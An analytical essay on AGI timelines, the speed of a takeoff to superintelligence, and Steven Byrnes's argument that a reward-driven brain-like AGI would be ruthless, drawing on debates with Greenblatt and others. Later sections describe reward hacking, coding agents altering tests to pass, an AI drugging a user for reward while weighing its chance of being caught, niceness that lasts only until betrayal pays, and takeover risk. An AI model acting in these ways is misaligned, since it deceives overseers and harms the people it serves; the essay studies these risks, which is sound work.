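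Demski attributed the drop after 2030 to money. Companies were increasing the computing power of their largest training systems by about 3.55 times a year, and he thought they couldn't continue much beyond 2028 to 2030. If superintelligence hadn't arrived by then, progress would slow, and the failure would also be evidence against the methods. But he conceded that if companies only scaled up, by about 568 times between July 2025 and July 2030, he would give superintelligence no more than a 10% chance of arriving by then. Most of his 50% to 60% estimate therefore depended on new training methods, which are also hard to predict.

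He thought LLMs would help people find those methods. A professor of AI might have a vision that takes several generations of graduate students 30 years to build, and good enough coding tools might cut that to a few weeks. Benson-Tilsen accepted that AI could speed up the research that matters, but doubted it would more than double the pace. He said most researchers never have an idea of the kind needed, lucky ones have one, and only a genius has several. He also thought the AI companies weren't working on the right problem, so it made little difference how fast they went.

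By the end of the debate, Demski had lowered his estimate to about 30%. He thought companies developed a major new training method about once every two years, which left time for only one or two more before the money ran out, unless AI research assistants sped up the work. He had gone in suspecting that his view depended on whom he had spoken to last, and the debate moved his estimate by at least 20 percentage points with little new evidence. That is a reason to treat anyone's stated percentage as rough.

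Demski closed by imagining that within two years AI would write working code and do routine mathematics without much creativity, and that this would "open the floodgates". Coding agents reached roughly that standard within months. The estimates of a 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering at AI companies in early 2026 are below Benson-Tilsen's limit of two, and they don't measure the kind of research he meant. He also predicted that for the next few years LLMs probably wouldn't come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, and the results of 2026 have not clearly refuted him.

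### If LLMs fail, why expect anything soon?

Many people expect AGI soon only because LLMs have been successful. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* argued that anyone who thinks LLMs will fail should therefore feel relieved. A few years of impressive chatbots are not evidence that researchers are one insight away from discovering the brain's algorithm.

Another reader replied that a training run on the scale of a human lifetime, which cost roughly $200,000 in 2025, would cost only about $30,000 within five years. Many groups could then afford such experiments, while companies invested far more in AI research than before. The reader still thought these reasons alone justified at most about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years, or around 20% if progress with LLMs stalled. If development takes three years after the discovery, 20% corresponds to a yearly chance of discovery of about 3%.

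The first reader asked why anyone should use a lifetime of computing as the measure, when evolution needed vastly more to produce the brain. The second gave some weight to both, but less to evolution because it is so wasteful. They ended up nearly agreeing. Byrnes's estimate of the computing that AGI needs is much lower, and if it is right, cheaper chips wouldn't greatly raise the chance of AGI arriving in any given year.

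Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gets a shorter estimate in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects to wait about nine more years for an advance of that size. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives about 16 years for something as big as that. One common form of the law says that if the last such advance came a years ago, the chance of waiting more than t further years is:

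a / (a + t)

Alexander estimates a 25% chance of an advance as big as the transformer within three years, and of one as big as deep learning within a little over five. He concludes that a sceptic about LLMs should still take seriously the possibility of AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. He doesn't expect a long delay between discovery and use. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers.

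The method depends heavily on which advance one picks. The multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network on Alexander's list, dates from 1967. If the missing idea is as big as that one, the same formula gives a 25% chance that it arrives within about 20 years and a 50% chance within about 59. The law also predicts only when some advance of a given size will arrive, and that advance may not be the missing one. Chain-of-thought reasoning was on his list as a landmark of 2024, and it didn't supply what Byrnes says is missing. Alexander expects the growing number of researchers to make up for the easy ideas running out, and AI help to speed things up further. That is plausible, but the estimate would still be very uncertain after adjusting for it.

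His other argument is that the successor may continue the existing trend. Companies have no reason to gamble on a new paradigm while LLMs keep improving with scale. If LLMs stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try out existing proposals, and then progress at the old rate from where LLMs left off. This doesn't fit well with his nine-year median unless somebody has already invented the successor. Byrnes also expects something quite different, a method that needs far less computing, so he has no reason to think it would start where LLMs stopped or improve at the same rate.

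In a 2025 debate with Byrnes, a sceptic put the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under 0.1%, and argued that even if somebody found the right idea soon, they were extremely unlikely to turn it into a working AGI within seven years. Byrnes replied that in 2018 it would have sounded absurd to predict that an obscure technique would pass doctoral exams and solve olympiad problems within seven years, but it happened. He added that future researchers would have more computing power and better software, and suggested starting from roughly even odds that an idea gets from obscure papers to AGI in seven years or less.

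The sceptic replied that LLMs had not become AGI in their seven years, and that researchers had taken about four decades to get from backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks, to the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012. He also cited the people trying to build alternatives. LeCun published a plan for human-level AI in 2022 and said two years later that it would take at least a decade, probably much longer. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published his own plan in 2022 and later put the chance of understanding intelligence by 2030 at 25%.

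These examples support a development time longer than three years, but not a probability as low as 0.1%. With a 4% yearly chance and three years of development, the chance of AGI within seven years is 15%, and getting it below 0.1% requires near-certainty that development will take longer than that. The sceptic admitted that his confidence came from an intuition about how AI progresses. Byrnes had called his own example suggestive, and an obvious weakness is that he chose the technique that succeeded.

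### Who is paying for the search?

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company to pursue his alternative to LLMs. A well-known founder can raise money for such work, but Sutton has said that funding for fundamental AI research is hard to get, and it is probably harder for people with unusual ideas and no reputation. Meanwhile, the largest companies offer researchers high salaries and enormous computers to work on LLMs. If Benson-Tilsen is right that these companies are working on the wrong problem, most of the money in AI does little to raise the yearly chance of discovery.

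If extra funding doubled the yearly chance of discovering the new paradigm from 4% to 8%, the median wait for AGI would fall from 20 years to 11. LLM companies might provide that funding if their models stopped improving, as Alexander expects, so a failure of LLMs could bring the new paradigm closer. It could also frighten investors away from AI. A sceptic warned Byrnes that AI winters, when money and interest dried up, had lasted 30 years before. Byrnes agreed that there was no guarantee against another one, but said that people should prepare for a disaster that has a 10% or even a 1% chance of happening. If a winter cut the yearly chance of discovery to 1%, the chance of AGI within ten years would still be about 7%.

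## How quickly would it go from obscure to superintelligent?

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to remain a research curiosity until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that going from curiosity to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research over at most two years, so fifteen people could do it. *AI 2027* estimates that the same transition takes millions of person-years. People in AI safety call it a takeoff, and a sharp takeoff if it takes months or less.

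He starts counting when a system does something impressive that points towards AGI, such as helping with AI research or opening up a large new market. Before then, he expects the method to be about as famous as probabilistic programming (writing programs that reason about uncertainty), which beats a few benchmarks and has some keen supporters, though most people ignore it. His count leaves out the decades of work on toy models that come first, so he isn't saying that AGI will be quick to invent.

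### Why human level wouldn't be a stopping place

An LLM gets close to human level quickly by imitating human text, and Byrnes thinks that is also why it gets stuck there. A brain-like AGI would start out knowing nothing and have to learn its way up to human level. He compares it to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player but very little more to become far better than any human. He sees no reason why a system that can reach human understanding without copying it would stop there.

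He adds that any obstacle he can imagine between such a system and superintelligence would also have kept it from using language or doing intellectual work that LLMs can't. A new method will attract little attention or money until it does something LLMs can't, so the gap he is estimating shrinks as LLMs improve. A method that has to outdo the LLMs of 2026 to be noticed has less distance left to cover than one that only had to outdo GPT-3, so his estimate depends partly on where he starts counting.

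Byrnes sees plenty of room for AI to improve beyond human level. Developers could give an AI more neurons than a person has, run it faster, make it more curious and less interested in status, and make copies that share what they learn. He considers an objection in the style of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has long argued for a gradual takeoff, that developers could use these advantages earlier to make up for the weaknesses of a system still below human level. Byrnes replies that progress can be gradual only if something slow holds it back. This obstacle would have to allow the system to do impressive things but keep it from reaching superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. He also expects developers to find any missing details quickly in the neuroscience literature.

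He can't think of an obstacle, but that is weak evidence that none exists, since engineers often discover obstacles only when they reach them. One reader pointed out that people learn most of what they know from other people, so an AI that learned in the same way might also slow down around the level of its teachers. Another objected that a game-playing program gets an exact score after every game and loses nothing by failing, whereas in most fields experiments take time and money. This is a serious problem for the comparison with AlphaZero. An AI could practise mathematics much as AlphaZero practised chess, but it couldn't test new drugs that way.

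### Two weeks of training and no customers

Byrnes allows only a couple of weeks for a full training run because he assumes that computers can go through the equivalent of a human upbringing at least 100 times faster than a person, partly by having many copies gather experience at once. He thinks developers will do most of the work to speed up the method while it still seems irrelevant, because nobody would start a year-long run when a few months of engineering could shorten it. At the low end of his estimate, a single run takes the system past both thresholds in the same week.

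The resulting AI wouldn't know everything. If its training had included nothing about cryptocurrency, it might not be able to answer a question on the subject. But Byrnes thinks it could spend a day reading and trying out the code, and end up understanding cryptocurrency better than any human expert.

Byrnes doubts that anyone will release an earlier version to the public, and isn't sure that developers will use one much internally. Small experiments cost little, so a developer wouldn't need early revenue to pay for them. Engineers would do better to improve a mediocre model than to prepare it for customers, and developers might have safety or ethical worries about releasing it. He allows that an earlier version might earn money in robotics. Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, whereas Byrnes expects superintelligence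 to arrive without any such boom.

A developer could choose to go slowly only if it was far ahead and had kept its method secret. Byrnes thinks this could lengthen the takeoff by months at best.

### Why it needs no self-improving AI

The older version of this prediction, which people associate with Yudkowsky, had a small team building an AI that rewrote itself into a superintelligence within days or weeks. Its supporters called this "foom". Byrnes keeps the small team and the speed but doesn't need the rewriting. He explains the difference with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

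rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving

In *AI 2027*, improving AI is hard and keeps getting harder, but AI systems take over the research, and the research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Byrnes thinks that with the right method, progress from the first impressive result to superintelligence will stay easy enough for ordinary human effort. He agrees that an AI on this path would at some point become an excellent AI researcher and could speed up the remaining work. But he thinks an AI that good at research would be just as good at everything else, so the stage of development he and others disagree about would already be over.

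### The reply from Ryan Greenblatt

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, answered Byrnes by arguing that developers would combine an early, weak version of the new method with an LLM, which he thinks would make it part of the existing trend. Byrnes objected that imitation would hold the method back. Greenblatt replied that developers need only some way of using the data to benefit from imitation, not the brain's own algorithm. No human learner gets 10^26 operations' worth of training on the best human writing, and he thinks a brain-like system would probably do better with that training.

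He also expects the first versions to be inefficient. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. He suggests a slow obstacle that Byrnes couldn't think of. An early system might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime to match top experts, and reducing that to the brain's level would take a long time.

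Greenblatt put a 3% chance on the extreme version of the prediction, in which a team with less computing power than 32 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He said he might go a little higher out of respect for people who disagree. He gave about a 10% chance to a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research. He expects the takeoff to last from six months to a few years, depending on what one counts, and possibly closer to a decade. That range overlaps with Byrnes's, and the two disagree much more about whether the world would see powerful AI systems at work beforehand.

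He counts the enormous investment in AI as mild evidence for his side. People who expected gradual progress predicted it, while the older view that takeoff would be sudden implied almost nothing about it. He estimates that it favours the gradual view by about two to one, which would lower a 50% belief in a sudden takeoff to 33%, and a 10% belief to about 5%.

Another reader hoped that brain-like systems would learn poorly for a long time before they learned well, giving their developers time to take the danger seriously. Byrnes answered that this stage has been going on for decades and nobody pays attention because LLMs do everything these systems can do better and more cheaply.

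### Does progress have to come in thousands of small steps?

Greenblatt's wasteful early version would become efficient only gradually, and progress on LLMs seems to show how long that takes. Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Amodei guessed that better methods and software now improve efficiency about fourfold a year. If a new method needed thousands of small improvements, as LLMs did, its takeoff could last for years.

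Byrnes had asked Greenblatt what these improvements consisted of, and later made his own estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimated that, apart from the transformer and sensible settings for it, better learning algorithms have cut the cost of training less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Much of the rest came from better data. Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes the same argument from experience, without detailed evidence. Engineers have also worked to keep ever larger clusters busy, but those gains can't continue indefinitely because a chip can't be more than 100% busy.

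Byrnes thinks the eight-month figure is mostly an artefact of how Epoch measured progress. Suppose transformers beat the older recurrent networks by some factor on the small training runs of 2018, and by ten times that factor on the large runs of 2025. Epoch's method would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms even if nobody had changed the transformer. He relies on MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which found that most of the efficiency gained in pretraining over the past decade came from changes that help more as training runs grow. The other innovations it tested added up to less than a tenfold gain.

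Byrnes also applied his account to nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that a factor of 6 came from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the chips and 8 from better data, which multiply to 600. He picked these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

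He sees two reasons a brain-like method would reach its best performance faster than LLMs have. It wouldn't depend on training data, so researchers wouldn't have to spend a long time collecting and cleaning it. Its training runs would also be small, so they could test ideas quickly.

A reader objected that the MIT researchers had tested only a handful of innovations, and listed 15 more from recent Chinese models. One of these, Muon, is an improved procedure for adjusting weights that alone roughly doubles efficiency. Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5 times to 10 times. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. Its best guess for the coming year is a twentyfold reduction, with a range from 2 to 200. That is much faster than Byrnes's 30% a year, but developers who are catching up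 can train on the output of better models, which Byrnes would count as an improvement in data.

Byrnes doesn't regard the history of LLMs as strong evidence either way, but it poses a problem for his estimate. By his own account, LLMs passed the threshold of being clearly relevant to AGI some time ago, and far more than 30 person-years of work since then has not made them superintelligent. He can answer that they are the wrong kind of algorithm and ran into the limits of imitation. If so, no system has yet passed his threshold in the way he predicts, and his estimate has to rest on the comparison with games.

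### What happened in chess and Go

Greenblatt's main example against him is that in chess and Go, programs took many years to get from ordinary human play to beating the best humans. Chess programs were entering human tournaments by 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov thirty years later.

Byrnes instead compares LLMs to the older Go programs, which played respectably but not as well as top professionals, and the next paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that this doesn't match Byrnes's own prediction that a small team will surprise a world much like today's. If LLMs are like the old Go programs, they will first automate a large share of human work, and the new method will then need a year or two and vast amounts of computing power to overtake the best people.

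In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (June 2025), Greenblatt used DeepMind's published charts to calculate how quickly AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself, improved. He measured its progress in Elo points, a scale on which a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one of winning. Between about hour 15 and hour 40 of training, it rose from 2,400 points, roughly the level of the 1,000th best human, to 4,000, somewhat better than the best human.

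He then converted this into standard deviations, which measure how far someone is from the average compared with the usual spread. Among 100,000 players, the 1,000th best is about 2.3 standard deviations above the middle and the best is about 4.3, so the program gained roughly 1.9. It used 40/15, or about 2.7, times as much computing to do it:

1.9 ÷ log₁₀(40/15) ≈ 4.5 standard deviations per tenfold increase in computing

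Greenblatt estimates this at about 4 but thinks the true figure is lower. Comparing two points in one run can make progress look too fast, because developers adjust the training during the run and choose a network size suited to its end. The final AlphaGo Zero used a larger network and seems to have needed more computing to reach the same ratings. Greenblatt's final estimate is 2 to 4. He suspects that the original AlphaGo, which started by imitating human games, crossed the human range much more slowly. He also suspects the figure might be nearer 1 if the program couldn't search through possible moves during play.

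He defines a skilled human as 2 standard deviations above the middle and a strongly superhuman player as 7.5, or 3 beyond the best person. If a tenfold increase in computing adds s standard deviations, covering the 5.5 between them takes:

10^(5.5 / s) times as much computing

Greenblatt's answer is roughly 30 to 300 times. The formula gives 24 times for s = 4 and 560 times for s = 2, so his range is rounded. He describes it as very small in some ways and not that small in others.

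The speed depends on how much the first human-level run costs. Byrnes estimates that it would take 2 × 10^22 operations, which would cost about $13,000 at 2025 prices. Greenblatt's wasteful early system would cost 1,000 times as much, or $13 million. For each of these starting points, the table shows what a strongly superhuman system would cost if developers relied on computing alone.

| Standard deviations per tenfold increase | Where the figure comes from | Extra computing | Final run, Byrnes's starting cost | Final run, 1,000 times higher |
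|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Brain size and IQ, highest estimate | 8 times | $110,000 | $110 million |
| 4 | AlphaGo Zero, upper figure | 24 times | $320,000 | $320 million |
| 2 | AlphaGo Zero, lower figure | 560 times | $7.5 million | $7.5 billion |
| 1.2 | Greenblatt's best guess for AI that matches top humans | 38,000 times | $510 million | $510 billion |

The bottom row is based mainly on LLMs. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 on exams such as the LSAT, with perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective computing (computing adjusted for better algorithms). For the top row, Greenblatt used the weak correlation between brain size and IQ. A brain about 12% larger than average is associated with an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher. Making a brain ten times larger takes about 20 steps of 12%, which gives 20 × 0.3 = 6 standard deviations. He lists reasons this may be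 too high. For example, training a model ten times larger also takes more data, which would cut the figure to 3.

The brain figures favour Byrnes, since he expects AGI to work like a brain. At his starting cost, a start-up could pay for every row but the last. At Greenblatt's, the two Go rows range from a large company's budget to more than almost any company could spend on one run, and the bottom row is out of reach until developers find better algorithms. The Go results show that the jump could be cheap if the first human-level system is cheap. Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about that system's cost, so the Go results alone don't settle which of them is right.

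### If one of the premises fails

The claim that AGI will need little computing is the main support for the idea that a small, unnoticed team could build superintelligence. If the claim is wrong, only the owners of large clusters can reach superintelligence, and they will probably have powerful systems in use beforehand. Self-improvement, which Byrnes's argument doesn't need, could still make the last stage fast. Greenblatt's median estimate is that in the first year after AI fully automates AI research, it will make as much progress as a millionfold increase in computing would bring. At 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase, that adds about 7 standard deviations and leaves AI roughly 6 beyond the best people.

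If imitation turns out to help a brain-like system, developers will have something useful to sell much earlier. The system would then leave obscurity at a lower level of ability, and the transition to superintelligence would take longer, with more warning.

Byrnes's upper estimate of 30 person-years depends most on there being a simple core to discover. Suppose that a weak AGI already existed and researchers still had to find 20 innovations, which is the number that one critic suggested for the whole brain. If each took 50 person-years, the total would be 1,000. But by then many people would believe that the method led to AGI, and a large company could put 1,000 researchers on it. Byrnes's estimate of two years could therefore still be right even if his estimate of the work was far too low, as long as researchers could make the discoveries in parallel. Benson-Tilsen's view that many ideas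 are missing doesn't imply a slow takeoff, since researchers might have to find most of them before a system could do anything impressive.

Byrnes thinks a far better AGI could outbid or crush all the others even if mediocre, roughly human-level AGIs had already been working all over the world for five years. He thinks adding more stages wouldn't prevent this, because at least one step between stages would still be large enough. This assumes that ability arrives in a few big steps. If it rose steadily over several years, with many developers close behind one another, the newest system might have only a small lead over the rest.

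## Why does a later date not lower the risk in their view?

Byrnes judges the danger of AGI by how he expects the missing learning method to work, so he doesn't relax when AGI seems far off. Other people often judge both the date and the danger by how much LLMs impress them, so they relax when the models disappoint them.

If a catastrophe would follow soon after AGI, the chance of one by a given year is roughly:

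chance that AGI arrives by that year × chance that it then causes a catastrophe

Here is an invented example with three people. Anna expects LLMs to become AGI soon and sees a 30% chance that this ends in catastrophe. Boris thinks LLMs are a dead end. He gives researchers a 4% chance each year of finding a new method and allows three years to develop it, so his median date for AGI is 2046. He puts the chance that AGI then ends in catastrophe at 90%. Clara also expects AGI late, but she thinks it will almost certainly be safe.

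| | AGI by 2035 | AGI by 2060 | Catastrophe if AGI arrives | Catastrophe by 2035 | Catastrophe by 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 95% | 30% | 24% | 29% |
| Boris | 22% | 72% | 90% | 20% | 65% |
| Clara | 5% | 50% | 5% | 0.25% | 2.5% |

Anna gives the highest probability of a catastrophe by 2035, but Boris's probability for 2060 is more than twice hers. His estimate passes hers before 2040, when his reaches 33% and hers is still at most 30%. Boris and Clara would be on the same side in a debate about timelines, although he thinks a catastrophe by 2060 is about 26 times as likely as she does.

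If Boris moved all his predicted dates five years later, his figure for 2060 would fall only from 65% to 59%. His estimate of the chance that AGI eventually causes a catastrophe would still be 90%, unless he also believed people would use the extra five years to make it safer.

### The probabilities they give

Byrnes's 90% P(doom) isn't tied to a date. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) defines P(doom) as the probability of human extinction from AI if progress continues. The notes to Liron and Byrnes's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (2025) gave the 90% figure in August, and he repeated it to Shapira the following February. He added that he has a hard time imagining things going well, but that this partly reflects him and not just the world.

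In the 2026 essay he divides people who fear an AI catastrophe into two groups, and admits that he is caricaturing them. The larger group, which he loosely associates with the effective altruism movement and Anthropic's staff, puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% to 50%. He thinks they worry at least as much about AI-assisted bioterrorism or dictatorship as about a ruthless AI. His own group expects a ruthless superintelligence by default, and considers even a 50% chance of survival wildly optimistic. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes takeover risk as "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)", which is much closer to the larger group's view. On that view, people should try many different measures that each help a little.

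Benson-Tilsen's 5% chance of extinction within ten years looks low next to 90%, but he also doubts that AGI will come that soon. If he put the chance of AGI in that time at 10%, his 5% would imply a 50% chance that AGI, once built, would kill everyone. Similarly, Ruthenis warned that everyone would be dead within a year of the discovery, in the same essay where he guessed that the discovery would come in the 2030s.

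### Why Byrnes fears reward more than imitation

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that competent behaviour has different sources in LLMs and brain-like AGI. If an LLM writes a sentence that is part of a clever plan, he says, it is almost always because a person would have written something like it in the same situation. A brain-like AGI would write the sentence because it helped carry out the AGI's plan, and the AGI would have that plan because of the rewards it had received.

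LLMs learn from people in a way that people themselves can't. When an LLM sees in pretraining that the next letter is "a", training makes it more likely to write "a" there, so it acquires a behaviour just by observing it. A child who hears a word still has to work out how to make the sound, and has to want to make it. People are also more likely to take up skateboarding after seeing someone they admire do it than after seeing someone they despise do it.

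Byrnes thinks LLMs have mostly been nice because they imitate human writing. Kind behaviour in that writing is seldom the first step of a betrayal, so a model that copies the kindness will usually go on being kind. He agrees with most alignment researchers that the friendly models of 2025 were probably not secretly scheming.

An AI that learned entirely from rewards and planning wouldn't pick up kindness by watching people. Byrnes asks readers to imagine someone with no social instincts watching Ahmed queue for ice cream. She learns that people who queue get ice cream and that nobody minds. If she likes ice cream, she may join the queue, but nothing she sees makes her want to be like Ahmed or treat him well. She may understand his feelings perfectly, as a hunter understands an animal. Byrnes thinks people with normal social instincts find this hard to imagine, and so wrongly assume that any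 intelligent agent would come to share their concern for others. If kindness served such an agent's interests in 95% of situations, he wouldn't expect the agent to be kind in the other 5%.

Byrnes also appeals to the experience of people who built RL and planning systems before LLMs became popular. One program learned to pause Tetris forever so that it would never lose. Another got a high score in the boat-racing game Coast Runners in a way its programmers hadn't wanted. These examples are evidence that reward functions are easy to get wrong, but the programs were too simple to understand what anyone intended, so they are much weaker evidence about a system that does. He expects an AGI to understand its programmers' intentions very well and to treat them as one more fact about the world.

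### A reward for making people happy

Byrnes gives "it's good if the human is happy" as an example of an innocent-sounding goal. He thinks a powerful RL agent would pursue it by maximising the probability that the human is happy, and might forcibly drug the human to do so.

Suppose programmers write a reward function for a household AI. They can't put happiness itself into code, so the function checks the user's face and voice and gives the AI one point for every hour he seems happy. Over the next 1,000 hours, the AI can expect 600 points if it cooks for him and gives him good advice, or 990 if it drugs him (these numbers are invented). The function has no penalty for drugging him, so doing it earns the AI 390 more points.

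The programmers notice the problem and add a penalty of 5,000 points if they ever catch the AI drugging someone. The AI now compares 600 points with this:

990 − 5,000 × chance of getting caught

Drugging is still worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is below 390 ÷ 5,000, or 7.8%. A larger penalty would lower that threshold, but it wouldn't make the AI care about the user. Byrnes similarly expects an AI to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

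A well-written reward function might not be enough either. An AI that plans ahead must choose a plan before it gets the reward, so it relies on a learned estimate of how rewarding each plan will be. The estimate may be badly wrong about things the AI has never tried. Byrnes thinks that if an AI keeps learning as it works, the actual rewards will soon correct most such errors. He worries about actions that can't be undone, such as the AI creating another AGI or editing its own reward function, because the correction would come too late. He also worries about things the AI deliberately avoids trying, as people avoid drugs they don't want to become addicted to.

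One alternative is to replace the hand-written function with a second model that people have trained to tell good behaviour from bad, as LLM developers do. Byrnes thinks this works for LLMs only because developers use it gently. If they train too hard against the second model, the LLM learns to produce nonsense that scores well, such as the word "bean" over and over, which is harmless because the LLM has become worse at everything else. A brain-like AGI would learn to do useful things only through strong RL, so Byrnes expects that it would exploit the second model's mistakes competently. He admits that today's RL algorithms aren't that good, so his argument requires an algorithm that nobody has invented. He is confident that it can exist because he thinks the brain uses one.

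The brain is also the best counterexample to Byrnes's argument. If he is right about how it works, people learn from rewards and make plans, yet most of them aren't ruthless. He attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the human reward function. He guesses these would take dozens to hundreds of lines of code to write, but nobody knows what those lines are. He therefore expects a ruthless AGI only if developers build it before somebody finds an equivalent for AI, and finding one is the main aim of his research.

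He considers the problem easier than Yudkowsky does. Evolution could influence what people want only indirectly, by shaping their innate drives, but AGI programmers will get to write an AGI's drives. He also thinks a superintelligence could care about how things happen as well as how they end. An AI that wants a particular man to end up with power might lock him somewhere safe, gather as much power as possible and hand it to him later, whereas one that wants him to keep power throughout would presumably have to keep obeying him.

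One reader doubted that such preferences would last, because an AI with a personal rule against murder might build a successor without the rule, whereas an AI that wanted more people to be alive would make sure its successor wanted the same. Byrnes agreed that this was a problem for rules about an AI's own conduct, but thought that a desire for the world to keep some property continuously would carry over to a successor. He also listed three reasons why someone might expect an AI to be completely ruthless: ruthless AIs might defeat the others, ruthless aims might crowd out other aims within a single mind, and training might select for them. He called all three "directionally valid".

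### What if LLMs become AGI after all?

Byrnes thinks AGI would probably be ruthless even if he were wrong about LLMs. He knows of only two ways for an AI to achieve something impressive: it can copy what skilled people do, or it can search for actions that produce a result it wants. If LLMs continue to rely on copying, he thinks they will never get far beyond what people already know, and somebody will eventually invent an AI that does. If developers find a way to take LLMs that far, he thinks they will have to make the models rely on pursuing results, which would remove the reasons today's models are mostly nice. He also thinks an LLM-based AGI might invent the more dangerous kind.

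He thinks a new paradigm is the more likely of the two, but says the difference hardly matters for his purposes. His conclusion depends on there being no third way. One commenter on the essay listed more ways that people learn, such as noticing things that surprise them, which is neither copying nor pursuing a goal. The same commenter thought it more likely than not that an LLM-based AGI could stay decent if developers kept training its character as it learned. People interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often strengthens those values.

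Byrnes replied that an AI inventing one new field after another without human help needs some standard for deciding which ideas to keep. If the standard is whether an idea leads to good results, he expects the AI's niceness to fade as more of what it knows comes from the new learning.

If each year of new learning replaced a tenth of whatever determines an LLM's behaviour, the original training would account for 0.9^20, or about 12%, after 20 years and about 0.5% after 50. If a fifth of each year's learning were character training, the share that favours decency would never drop below 20%. Nobody knows whether 20% would be enough, and an AI's behaviour may not depend on such proportions at all. The two disagree because Byrnes assumes that the good influences come only at the start, while the commenter expects developers to keep adding them.

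A weaker version of the commenter's idea already has some support. A reader who works with coding agents pointed out that an agent can often pass a test by changing it. Agents occasionally do this, but they usually write the code the user wanted. So some RL is compatible with decent behaviour, at least in models that start out imitating people.

Greenblatt's expectation that developers will build LLMs into the new method also matters for safety because, if he is right, the new AI might still get some of its behaviour from imitating people. He didn't claim that this would be enough to make it safe, and in a comment on *Foom & Doom 2* he agreed that the two kinds of AI can be very different to align. Byrnes doesn't expect the new method to include LLMs.

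### How LLMs have behaved so far

In 2025 Byrnes wrote that pretraining gives an LLM a lot of behaviour that is nice and stays nice, a little that is nice only until there is an opportunity to betray someone, and a lot that is incoherent or grumpy. In his account, training on human feedback removes most of the incoherent and grumpy behaviour, but it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of niceness, so their ratio stays the same. RL from verifiable rewards selects for success by any means, and he expected it to increase the treacherous kind. He thought companies could reduce this effect by fixing tasks that rewarded cheating, but he didn't know whether they could eliminate it.

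He cited reports from heavy users that the reasoning models of the time lied and cheated much more than the previous generation. OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted training models on faulty tasks that rewarded cheating.

By February 2026, Byrnes thought the companies had more or less worked out how to limit the damage. In their interview that month, Shapira said that Claude Code worked on a task for a while and then stopped to wait for the next instruction. He had expected it to be harder to build agents that simply did what people wanted, and he was now slightly less worried.

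This is only weak evidence that companies can use more RL without making their models treacherous, because on Byrnes's account, temporary niceness looks just like real niceness until the AI has an opportunity to betray people. A coding agent has little to gain by betraying the programmer it helps, so even a long record of good conduct at such work is a poor guide to how it would behave with more at stake.

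Byrnes told Shapira that Claude's niceness is no evidence either way about more powerful future AI. By the same reasoning, cheating by LLMs doesn't confirm his forecast about brain-like AGI. The cheating is more relevant to the years before brain-like AGI arrives. If Boris decided that LLMs themselves had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2035, his total for that date would rise from 20% to about 24%, the same as Anna's. Someone who thinks LLMs are a dead end could therefore be as worried about the next decade as someone who expects them to become AGI.

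### Would more time help?

A later date would give people longer to prepare, which is the simplest reason to think it would be safer. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that produced *AI 2027*, proposed in July that the world delay superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, but they want to slow research down, make AI companies disclose more and spread power across more companies and countries. *How hard a problem is alignment* estimates that researchers might have done 10% to 20% of the necessary work, and concludes that they won't finish in time at the current pace. It recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining more time.

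Byrnes agrees that more time would help, but only if somebody uses it to work on the problem. He wants researchers to solve alignment long before anyone has a brain-like AGI, and he told Shapira that he keeps some of his ideas about the missing method to himself because "I don't think we're ready for next-paradigm AI yet". If he is right that most safety researchers study only LLMs, the years before AGI may help less than they seem to. For example, if 5% of the field's work applied to the new kind of AI, 20 years would produce as much useful research as one year in which everyone worked on it.

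How much a delay lowers the risk depends on how fast useful research progresses. If AGI would carry a 90% risk today and each year of research removed 5% of the remaining risk, the risk after 20 years would be 0.9 × 0.95^20, or about 32%. If each year removed only 1%, it would be about 74%. Greenblatt thinks many current safety techniques would transfer to the new kind of AI, so he has reason to expect a rate closer to the faster one. Byrnes expects a rate closer to the slower one, though he hopes to speed it up.

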